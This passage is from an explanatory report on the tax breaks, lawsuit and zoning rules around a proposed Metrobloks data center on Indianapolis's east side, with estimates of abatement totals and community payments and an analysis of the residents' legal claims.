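Metrobloks negotiated its package with Indy Economic Development, which Mayor Hogsett's administration created in 2025 to attract businesses. The organization recommends an offer, staff at the Department of Metropolitan Development process it, and the commission approves or denies it and can ask for conditions. Mirror Indy (2026) describes two abatements in the city documents:

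- On the site and buildings, Metrobloks would save $13.5 million over 10 years.
- On new equipment, it would save $42 million over 15 years, through a 90 percent abatement.

Together these come to $55.5 million. If the 90 percent reduction applies every year, the full tax on the equipment would be about $46.7 million and Metrobloks would pay about $4.7 million of it, or roughly $310,000 a year. The 15-year term is long compared with the seven-year term for a cable manufacturer in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Prysmian Cables & Systems USA, LLC 7-year Personal Property Tax Abatement* (2026), although one example doesn't establish what is normal.

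Mirror Indy clarified on July 29 that a future tenant could save up to $339 million more on new equipment, which could bring the package to as much as $395 million, about seven times the headline figure. Metrobloks had no tenants lined up in September 2025, when Popescu told residents that tenants might include hospitals, phone companies and gaming firms, Mirror Indy reported. The $339 million is therefore an estimate based on what unknown companies might install.

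City staff wrote that the project "would not be economically feasible without the tax abatement incentive." This is the main argument for the package, because if that is true, the city gives up no tax it could otherwise have collected. But Mirror Indy's account of the documents includes no financial analysis to support the claim. Metrobloks's own savings equal about 8.5 percent of its planned spending, and less in today's money because they would be spread over 15 years. Savings of that size could determine whether a developer with little funding gets a loan, but they could also just raise the return on a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

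The argument is stronger for tenants, because a company choosing where to put expensive computers can compare tax bills between cities, and other places offer breaks too. KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026) describes the incentives for Metrobloks' campus in Missouri, which equal about 14 percent of that project's reported $1.4 billion cost. The comparison is rough because the two states tax property differently, but it suggests that the July request was not unusually large for this company.

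City officials disagreed about the package. Megan Vukusich, who directs the Department of Metropolitan Development, said the department did not support it because the council was trying to create a data center moratorium. That reason is a little odd, since a moratorium would not have affected projects that already had approval. Mayor Hogsett's office had declined to get involved in the rezoning, but on July 31 it said he supported abatements for all three approved data centers, according to Benson (2026).

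### Where the $183 million could come from

The July figures come from city documents. The December figure is less reliable because it comes from an unsigned Focal News article that cites no document for it. The article dates the package to October and attributes all of the savings, on both real estate and equipment, to Metrobloks itself. Yet on October 8, the day after a public meeting on the tax breaks, Benson still called it a $56 million package. Joe Tamborello, a vice president at Indy Economic Development, told Focal News in December that the offer "remains unchanged", but the article does not specify since when.

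By a rough calculation, Metrobloks could hardly save $183 million on the investment described in July. If the buildings were assessed at their full $250 million cost and taxed at 3 percent, the tax would be $7.5 million a year, or $75 million over ten years. Adding the $46.7 million in tax on equipment brings the total to about $122 million. Even if the city abated all of it, the savings would fall about $61 million short. Extending the building abatement to 15 years would raise the maximum only to about $159 million.

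The larger figure must therefore reflect something else, such as tenants' equipment, a bigger investment or a much longer period. Tenants' equipment is the best explanation because the city appears to have counted tenants in the other east-side case. The $113 million package for DC BLOX included $8.9 million on buildings, $11.6 million on the developer's equipment and $92.5 million for future tenants (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). If the $183 million for Metrobloks was counted the same way, about $127 million of it would be for tenants.

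That still doesn't match the $339 million figure from July. The city may have lowered its estimate of how much equipment tenants would install, or counted the equipment for fewer years. Companies often replace servers after about five years, so a 15-year abatement could cover three generations of machines if replacements qualify. The commission should ask whether they do, because that could change the cost by tens of millions of dollars.

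The total for the Sabey data center in Decatur Township also changed. Mirror Indy (2026) reported a total of nearly $188 million in an article updated on September 1 with corrected city numbers. *City approves $240 million tax break* (Cassel, 2026) reports that the commission approved more than $240 million on September 16. Whatever caused the increase, early totals for these packages do not reliably predict the final ones.

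### How much Metrobloks would invest

The July documents mostly explain why published investment figures differ. The $250 million covers redeveloping the site and constructing the buildings. Metrobloks expects to spend another $406 million on equipment, for a total of $656 million. The $500 million that reporters cited in April is probably an earlier round estimate for the whole project, but it doesn't match any combination of the July figures.

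Mirror Indy gives servers and routers as examples of the equipment, which is surprising for a landlord whose tenants would normally bring their own. Much of the $406 million may instead be for chillers, generators and electrical gear. The $656 million total is about $12 million for each of the 53 MW of planned computer capacity, close to what the industry commonly spends on a data center without servers. If the total does exclude tenants' computers, they would be an additional expense and could easily cost more than everything Metrobloks builds.

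Outlets differ just as widely on the investment in the DC BLOX project. Fenwick puts it at $2 billion, Weddle (2026), in *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*, at $1.8 billion, and Indianapolis Business Journal's *East-side data center withdraws $113M tax-abatement request* (2026) at $1.4 billion. Investment totals for data centers are hard to compare unless reports specify whose equipment they include.

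### The claimed $10 million a year

In April, Mirror Indy reported an estimate that the project would provide $10 million a year in property tax, but didn't specify whether that was before or after abatement. The two sides were still negotiating the abatement then, so the estimate is very unlikely to have accounted for the terms that staff recommended in July.

The amounts also suggest that the $10 million is a figure before abatement. Under the generous assumptions used above, the company would owe at most about $10.6 million a year on its buildings and equipment, on average, during the first decade. The July abatements would reduce that to about $6.5 million. The real amount could be much lower, because assessors often value specialized buildings well below what they cost. If the building abatement followed the declining schedule in the earlier example, savings of $13.5 million would imply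 a full building tax of only about $2.5 million a year. The company would then owe less than $6 million a year on buildings and equipment before any abatement, and the $10 million would have to include taxes from tenants.

Metrobloks would still pay far more tax than the site generates as a truck and trailer lot. In its letter to the commission, Indy Economic Development predicted "exponentially increased tax revenue from the site". The wording is imprecise, but the claim is believable. The buildings would also owe full tax after the tenth year.

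The city government would share the property tax with schools, libraries and other local bodies. Indiana limits how much most of them can raise each year, so new taxable property partly lowers other owners' rates instead of adding revenue, and an abatement delays that relief. The abatement itself wouldn't add a new charge to residents' homes, but those who feared that the project would raise their property taxes could reasonably complain that they would miss some of the benefit.

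### Jobs

Mirror Indy's account of the tax package gives no job numbers beyond the company's earlier mention of dozens of construction jobs and fewer permanent ones. More specific figures are most likely to be in the Statement of Benefits, a state form on which abatement applicants estimate their number of employees and salaries.

The cost per permanent job would almost certainly be high. If the center employed 60 people, one for each parking space in its variance, the $56 million package would cost about $930,000 per job. The actual number could be higher or lower, since data centers operate in shifts. But jobs alone can't plausibly justify the tax breaks, so the case for them depends on later tax revenue and the payments to the neighborhood.

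### The community payments

Metrobloks first pledged at least $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in Martindale-Brightwood. On April 1, Popescu told the commission that the money for infrastructure could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of the abatement. The July documents added pedestrian improvements to the list of uses but gave no exact amount. By October 7, according to Focal News, the company was offering at least $22.5 million for workforce, housing and other programs, and potentially another $10 million later.

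This is nine times the original pledge and large by local standards. In an article about the city's abatement program, Indianapolis Business Journal counted just over $2 million in workforce training commitments. Residents who rejected the first offer helped create pressure for a better one, although Popescu had already tied the amount to the abatement.

That link also means that part of the payment is money the developer would otherwise owe in tax. DC BLOX (2026) described its own expected community payment as "a giveback of part of the abated amount." The arrangement can still favor Martindale-Brightwood, but it is worse for the rest of the county. Ordinary property tax would be spread across many public bodies, while the payment would go to the neighborhood that has to live with the building.

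The share that the neighborhood would receive depends heavily on which savings are counted:

| Package | Tax savings | Community payment | Payment as share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrobloks, company only (July) | $56 million | $22.5 million | 40% |
| Metrobloks, total reported in December | $183 million | $22.5 million | 12% |
| Metrobloks, with the July maximum for tenants | $395 million | $22.5 million | 6% |
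| DC BLOX, company only | $20.5 million | $28.5 million | 139% |
| DC BLOX, with tenants | $113 million | $28.5 million | 25% |

The further $10 million would raise the Metrobloks share of the December total to about 18 percent. DC BLOX offered a better ratio by either method, and its offer exceeded its own direct savings. If the $183 million includes tenants, the fairest comparison is 12 percent for Metrobloks and 25 percent for DC BLOX, so the city had some reason to ask Metrobloks for more.

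Published accounts do not specify who would hold the $22.5 million, who would choose the projects, when the company would have to pay, or what would trigger the extra $10 million. A fund that residents help run would be quite different from a list of city sidewalk projects, even if both cost the same.

The city has ways to enforce such promises. In a resolution on an earlier abatement, the Metropolitan Development Commission refers to a Statement of Benefits and a signed memorandum of agreement with the recipient. Another resolution allows the commission to end an abatement under listed conditions, the first of which concerns construction. If the Metrobloks agreement makes the community payments a condition, the commission could threaten to take away the company's remaining tax savings. That threat would weaken as the savings ran out, so early payments on fixed dates would better protect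 the neighborhood.

Enforcement would depend on the commission unless the agreement gave a neighborhood group its own right to sue. Enforcement would also depend on whether the agreement bound a later partner or buyer.

### The October meeting and the delays

The commission first took up the package on July 15 and scheduled a public hearing for August 5. City official Kathy Frazier-Battle then asked for two more weeks to finalize an outline of the company's community commitments, and the commission moved the hearing to August 19. Indy Economic Development postponed it several more times to work out details.

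The organization held its October 7 meeting at Frederick Douglass Park and said the purpose was transparency and continued engagement with the community. Benson reported that many residents left unsure how the neighborhood would benefit, and that many still didn't want the data center at all. Cierra Johnson, who lives near the site, had considered moving. "I cannot sacrifice the health and safety of my family for any reason," she said.

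At that meeting, Indy Economic Development explained to opponents the tax breaks it had negotiated and recommended. It had also supported the rezoning. Its job is to promote development, so this wasn't improper, but residents had good reason to want someone independent to check the claim that the project needed the money.

### Why the council had a say over DC BLOX

The council could vote on the DC BLOX tax breaks because that site is in a tax-increment financing (TIF) district, where the tax from rising property values goes into a fund for local improvements. Focal News reports that the council had to approve diverting that revenue. The Metrobloks site is not in a TIF district, so the commission alone decides on tax breaks there, and Gibson has no vote on them either.

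This difference gave opponents of DC BLOX 25 elected officials to lobby, and it does not depend on which project is larger or closer to homes. A council committee recommended against that package in November, and DC BLOX withdrew its request on December 2, five days before the full council was due to vote. Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican councilor for the district and a supporter of the project, told Fenwick there was "no path forward on votes."

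The next day, eight residents of Martindale-Brightwood and Irvington, a neighborhood near the DC BLOX site, gathered outside the City-County Building to ask the commission to reject the Metrobloks package. Megan Lapa of Irvington said the neighbors in Martindale-Brightwood "deserve the same outcome that Irvington fought for."

The commission has been more receptive to these requests. It approved Sabey's package in September by votes of 6-1 and 5-2, without a council vote. Metrobloks needs four votes from the seven sitting members, and the mayor appointed four of them. If those four follow the mayor's stated position, they can approve the package without votes from the council's appointees. They don't have to follow it, and the DC BLOX withdrawal may make some of them more cautious.

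Indy Economic Development expects the commission to hear the case on December 16. Rejecting the package would make the data center more expensive to build but would not undo the rezoning. The neighborhood could also lose most of the $22.5 million, because Popescu tied the larger payment to the abatement. Rejection would stop the project if Metrobloks can't afford to build without the tax breaks, but residents who oppose them risk getting the data center with little more than the original $2.5 million.

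## What the lawsuit and the city's later rules could change

Rejecting the tax package would leave the rezoning in place, but a court could overturn it. On May 1, 2026, the Hoosier Environmental Council and five people who live or own homes near 25th Street and Sherman Drive sued over the commission's approval. They asked for an injunction barring Metrobloks from starting construction and for a declaration that the rezoning approval is invalid.

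WFYI lists Metrobloks, the commission and Sherman Investments LLC as defendants. The Indiana Lawyer also lists the Department of Metropolitan Development, perhaps because its staff work for the commission. Neither outlet lists the council as a defendant, although the council made the final decision on the rezoning.

The case is in Marion Superior Court 6, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Across the three outlets' reports, the plaintiffs make five main claims:

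- The commission misapplied the standards for granting variances.
- Metrobloks did not adequately study environmental impact, water use, utility use and traffic.
- Building on a site with a history of industrial pollution could contaminate groundwater.
- The commission failed to consider environmental justice.
- The project conflicts with the neighborhood's quality-of-life plan.

These are allegations. The complaint is good evidence of who is suing, what they want and why they think the approval was unlawful, but it doesn't show that the groundwater is at risk. Only a ruling can establish whether the commission broke the law, and even a ruling wouldn't settle whether the data center would be good for its neighbors.

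By December 5, no news outlet had reported an answer from the defendants, a motion to dismiss, a hearing date or a ruling. On December 3, Focal News still described the project as the subject of a court case. Tyler Ochs, the company's attorney, declined to comment on the case in May. The court's docket would be a better guide to the case's progress than news coverage.

The suit may also give residents leverage. Cierra Johnson told Mirror Indy that she would prefer no data center, but that if one is built, she wanted "real investment in the neighborhood that is enforceable." Lenders tend to dislike unresolved lawsuits over zoning, so Metrobloks has a reason to settle even if it expects to win.

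### Why it matters which approval they are challenging

Mirror Indy describes the suit as a challenge to the variances, while WFYI and The Indiana Lawyer say it challenges the rezoning. The suit may well challenge both, but Indiana courts handle the two differently.

A variance applies existing rules to one property, so the courts treat it as an administrative decision, and opponents can petition for judicial review. A rezoning changes the rules, so it is a legislative act, like passing an ordinance. The state's judicial review law for zoning expressly excludes legislative acts, as Counsel Stack's *Exclusive means for judicial review of zoning decisions* (2026) shows.

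People who oppose a rezoning can still sue, usually by asking for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on whether a government act is valid. Landowners in Lake County did this after their county council rezoned 600 acres of farmland for a stone quarry, in a case that reached the appeals court (Vaidik, 2013). But judges defer heavily to elected bodies. In a Madison rezoning case, the Court of Appeals considered only whether the city's decision was arbitrary or capricious, and found that a "rational basis" was enough to uphold it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA reinstates Madison City Council rezoning denial*. Opponents of a rezoning in Brownsburg, west of Indianapolis, lost without a trial, and the Indiana Court of Appeals (2022) affirmed the ruling.

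Residents filed the Metrobloks suit on May 1, probably because variances don't go on to the council. Indiana allows 30 days to petition for review of a zoning decision, and May 1 was the thirtieth day after the commission's vote. Residents who waited for the council's May 4 vote would have missed the deadline to challenge the variances. Opponents of the Sabey and DC BLOX data centers also filed on the thirtieth day after the commission approved those projects.

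The residents sued on May 1, in time to challenge the variances but before the rezoning was final. Metrobloks could therefore argue that their challenge to the rezoning came too early and named the wrong body. The residents could have fixed this by amending their complaint after May 4 to challenge the council's approval, or by filing a second suit. No report mentions either step. If they took neither, their case against the rezoning is considerably weaker than their case against the variances.

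The lawsuit may also have come too late to challenge the variances. The hearing examiner granted them on February 12, so if the opponents' appeal to the commission covered only the rezoning, the 30-day deadline passed in March. But Mirror Indy described the commission as approving variances on April 1, which suggests that the appeal covered both.

### The legal test

For a variance, the challengers have to prove that the decision was invalid and that it prejudiced them, meaning that it harmed their interests. The statute also requires the judge to assess the decision as of the time the commission made it (Counsel Stack's *Burden of demonstrating invalidity of zoning decision; grounds for relief* (2026)). A judge can grant relief on any of five grounds, which a summary by Indiana Courts (2018) of another Indianapolis case sets out. Simplified, they are that the decision:

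1. was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law;
2. violated a constitutional right;
3. went beyond the body's legal authority;
4. did not follow the required procedure; or
5. lacked substantial evidence.

"Substantial evidence" is a low standard. It means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one.

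The judge also works from the record that was before the commission, with limited exceptions. Under Indiana Code's *Review of facts confined to record*, the court may not hear the case afresh or "substitute its judgment for that of the board." New soil tests at Sherman Drive or new research on house prices would normally come too late. Mirror Indy found that nearby homes had gained less value than the local average at three of the four data center sites it examined. That finding might have been useful testimony in April, but it probably can't help now unless someone gave it to the commission.

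Residents also can't rely on a 2024 change in Indiana law that reduced the deference judges give to state agencies. Schroeder explains in *New Review Standards Don't Apply to Zoning Appeals* that the Court of Appeals has since held that the change doesn't apply to zoning appeals. Judges do decide for themselves what a zoning ordinance means, because that is a question of law. The residents' best chance is therefore to argue that the commission misread or skipped a legal requirement. Arguing that it weighed the evidence badly is much less promising.

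### How the residents' claims compare with the test

No judge has assessed these claims, so the following is analysis based on the reported grounds and the planning file.

The variance claim looks strongest, especially on height. Indiana law allows a variance from a standard such as a height limit only if the variance would not injure public health, safety, morals or general welfare and would not substantially harm the use and value of neighboring property. Applying the standard strictly must also cause "practical difficulties" in using the property.

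The last requirement is the hardest for Metrobloks to meet. Its two buildings would cover no more than about 28 percent of the land, so the site seems to have room for lower, wider ones. Planning staff justified the 70-foot height mainly by requiring trees and other screening, which helps the neighbors but doesn't explain why 38 feet would be impractical. Metrobloks could answer that data halls need high ceilings and rooftop cooling equipment, and that a substation, drainage and landscaping would use up much of the open land. A judge would probably accept this explanation if it appears in the written findings that the hearing examiner adopted and the record supports it. The residents have a real argument if the findings only state that a difficulty exists.

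Neither side estimated the effect on property values, which is another possible gap. The commission could reasonably have relied on the industrial zoning and the screening, but it needed some basis for finding no substantial harm.

The setback and parking variances are harder to attack, because a neighbor would struggle to show harm from either.

The claim about inadequate studies depends on whether any law required them. Indiana has no general rule that a private developer must complete an environmental impact study before a local zoning vote, and the news reports don't mention a city requirement that Metrobloks ignored. The company did submit a noise study and told the hearing examiner about its phase one assessment. The lack of other studies could still support the variance claim if it left the commission with no evidence on one of the three requirements. Opponents of a data center in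 Pittsboro, in neighboring Hendricks County, also complain about missing traffic and environmental studies, but they allege in addition that officials gave too little notice of the rezoning (The Indiana Lawyer's *Pittsboro residents ask court to halt planned Hendricks County data center*).

That difference could matter because a missed notice is easier to prove than poor judgment. The Indiana Lawyer cites a court that threw out a data center rezoning in Prince William County, Virginia, and that case also involved improper notice of a vote. As of May 2026, it was awaiting consideration by the state's supreme court. None of the reported claims against Metrobloks concerns notice.

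The groundwater claim is a weak reason to overturn the approval, even if the soil is contaminated. Johnson and Ochs disagreed about contamination at the examiner's hearing, and a judge would probably treat that as a factual dispute for the commission to settle. That would frustrate residents, but they needed to demand soil samples before the vote.

Environmental justice is the residents' most serious moral argument, but it fits the legal test poorly. It isn't one of the three requirements for a variance or one of the factors Indiana tells officials to consider in a rezoning, which are the comprehensive plan, current conditions, the most desirable use of the land, property values and responsible growth. A constitutional claim of racial discrimination would generally require proof that officials intended to discriminate, which is much harder than showing that a Black neighborhood has more than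 its share of industry. The neighborhood's history of pollution would be more useful as evidence that additional diesel exhaust would injure public health there, even if the same amount would be tolerable elsewhere.

Residents probably won't win the case on the neighborhood's quality-of-life plan either, since it does not appear to be part of the comprehensive plan. The comprehensive plan's own condition about neighboring homes gives them a better argument, because C-S projects have to conform to that plan. News reports don't mention this argument, though the complaint may include it. The court would still apply the lenient test for rezonings, and the staff's recommendation alone might provide a rational basis.

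The council's process is a possible weakness in the city's defense. In the Madison case, the judges noted that the city council had received information on the required factors, then weighed and discussed them. The Indianapolis council approved the Metrobloks rezoning without holding its own hearing. The council routinely relies on the commission's hearings, and a court would most likely accept its reliance on the two-hour hearing in this case, but the Madison decision doesn't clearly help the city on this point.

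Johnson also said the decision "may have been predetermined." To prove that in court, residents would probably need evidence that particular commissioners had made up their minds before the hearing. Indy Economic Development's letters show that an organization led by the mayor wanted the project, but its staff did not vote on it.

### Ways to lose before the merits

Many zoning challenges fail on procedure. The people suing must show that the decision harmed them specifically, and in the 2018 Indianapolis case a trial judge ruled that the challenger had not. The five neighbors should be able to show this, at least on height. The Hoosier Environmental Council, a statewide group, would find it harder on its own.

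Challengers also have to give the court the official record on time. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2015) called this a "bright-line rule" and ruled against a company that had missed the deadline in a case from Pittsboro. Late petitions also fail. Pyle (2025), deciding for the same court, ruled against a landowner in the town of Utica for this reason.

The lawsuit over Sabey's data center shows how these rules might come up. Arie Lipinski, an environmental and property rights attorney, represents the residents in both cases. On June 15, the Sabey defendants asked the judge to dismiss the residents' petition because it "fails to comply with all statutory requirements," Gabriel (2026) reports. Metrobloks could try the same approach, but a ruling in the Sabey case would not bind the judge in the Metrobloks case. One of the main arguments made by Sabey's opponents is that it used a variance to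 avoid a full rezoning and a council vote. That argument doesn't apply to Metrobloks, which went through both.

A win for the plaintiffs might not end the project. If a judge finds that the commission granted a variance unlawfully, the judge would usually set the decision aside and send the case back. The commission could then hold another hearing, write better findings and approve the same height again. If it refused, Metrobloks could redesign the buildings to fit under 38 feet. A ruling against the rezoning would do much more damage to the project, partly because of the city's later rules.

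### The rules that came afterwards

In April 2026, the month the commission approved Metrobloks, the city published a draft ordinance on data centers. It would create a special zoning district for them, so each new data center would need its own rezoning and public hearing. It would also set round-the-clock noise limits and minimum distances from places such as schools and churches. Developers would need an environmental operations plan before getting a building permit, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules*.

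The draft rules would have filled some of the gaps in the Metrobloks approval, such as the missing decibel limit, but they might not have kept the project off Sherman Drive. Critics complained that the draft placed no meaningful limits on where data centers could go, and a required distance from schools and churches does little for people who live across the street from a data center.

The commission postponed its hearings on the draft in May and June at the request of city staff, who said they were revising it and would be ready on July 1. The city still had no finished rules in August, when the council voted 23-1 to stop new data centers through the end of 2027. Council President Maggie Lewis said the pause would give councilors time to improve the regulations, Mirror Indy (2026) reports. Michael-Paul Hart cast the only vote against the pause and said he would rather have clear development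 standards.

Unlike Jesse Brown's resolution in May, the August measure was meant to be binding, so it also needed approval from the commission, which was due to vote on August 19. Focal News' *Indianapolis Opens Data Center Debate to Residents as Moratorium Holds* (2026) describes the moratorium as in effect on December 5, which implies the commission approved it. That day the Department of Metropolitan Development held the first of four open houses to collect residents' views. Officials had not said what specific rules might result.

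Neither measure stops Metrobloks, because both concern new projects and Metrobloks already had its approval. Under Indiana law, the rules in force when a developer applies for a permit also generally govern that application for at least three years, even if the rules later change. The residents can't use the later rules to show that the April decision was unlawful, because the judge has to assess it as of the time the commission made it.

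The moratorium could still affect Metrobloks if the residents win. Without the rezoning, the company would probably need a new approval for a data center, and the city isn't supposed to grant any until 2028. By then the new rules might be in place. A court defeat that would once have delayed the project by a few months could therefore delay it by more than a year, or end it. It is less clear whether the moratorium would block a new height variance for a data center that still had its zoning.

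The draft could also influence the tax negotiations. The commission can ask for conditions on an abatement, so it could require Metrobloks to meet the proposed noise limits in return for the tax savings. Neighbors would then have an enforceable limit without having to wait for the ordinance.

### Permits and construction

Metrobloks still needs a building permit, and it must fulfill the staff's commitments on noise monitoring and final plans before it can get one. Indiana also reviews the designs of large commercial buildings and regulates stormwater from construction sites of an acre or more. The generators would probably need a state air permit, which usually involves a public comment period that could give residents another chance to ask about diesel exhaust. Reporters haven't said which of these approvals, if any, Metrobloks has applied for.

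Construction had probably not begun by early December. Mirror Indy wrote in August that Metrobloks "is building" the data center, but it used the same words for DC BLOX, whose approval was less than four weeks old, so the phrase most likely meant only that the project had been approved. In October, Benson wrote that Metrobloks "plans to build" it, and no outlet has reported a groundbreaking.

Metrobloks also has a financial reason to wait for the commission's vote. Indiana generally expects a developer to secure a property tax abatement before starting work, so breaking ground earlier could put tens of millions of dollars in savings at risk. The lawsuit gives the company less reason to wait, since filing a suit doesn't normally stop construction by itself. If the commission approves the tax breaks on December 16 and no judge has ordered a halt, Metrobloks could start building once it has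 its permits, even with the case undecided.
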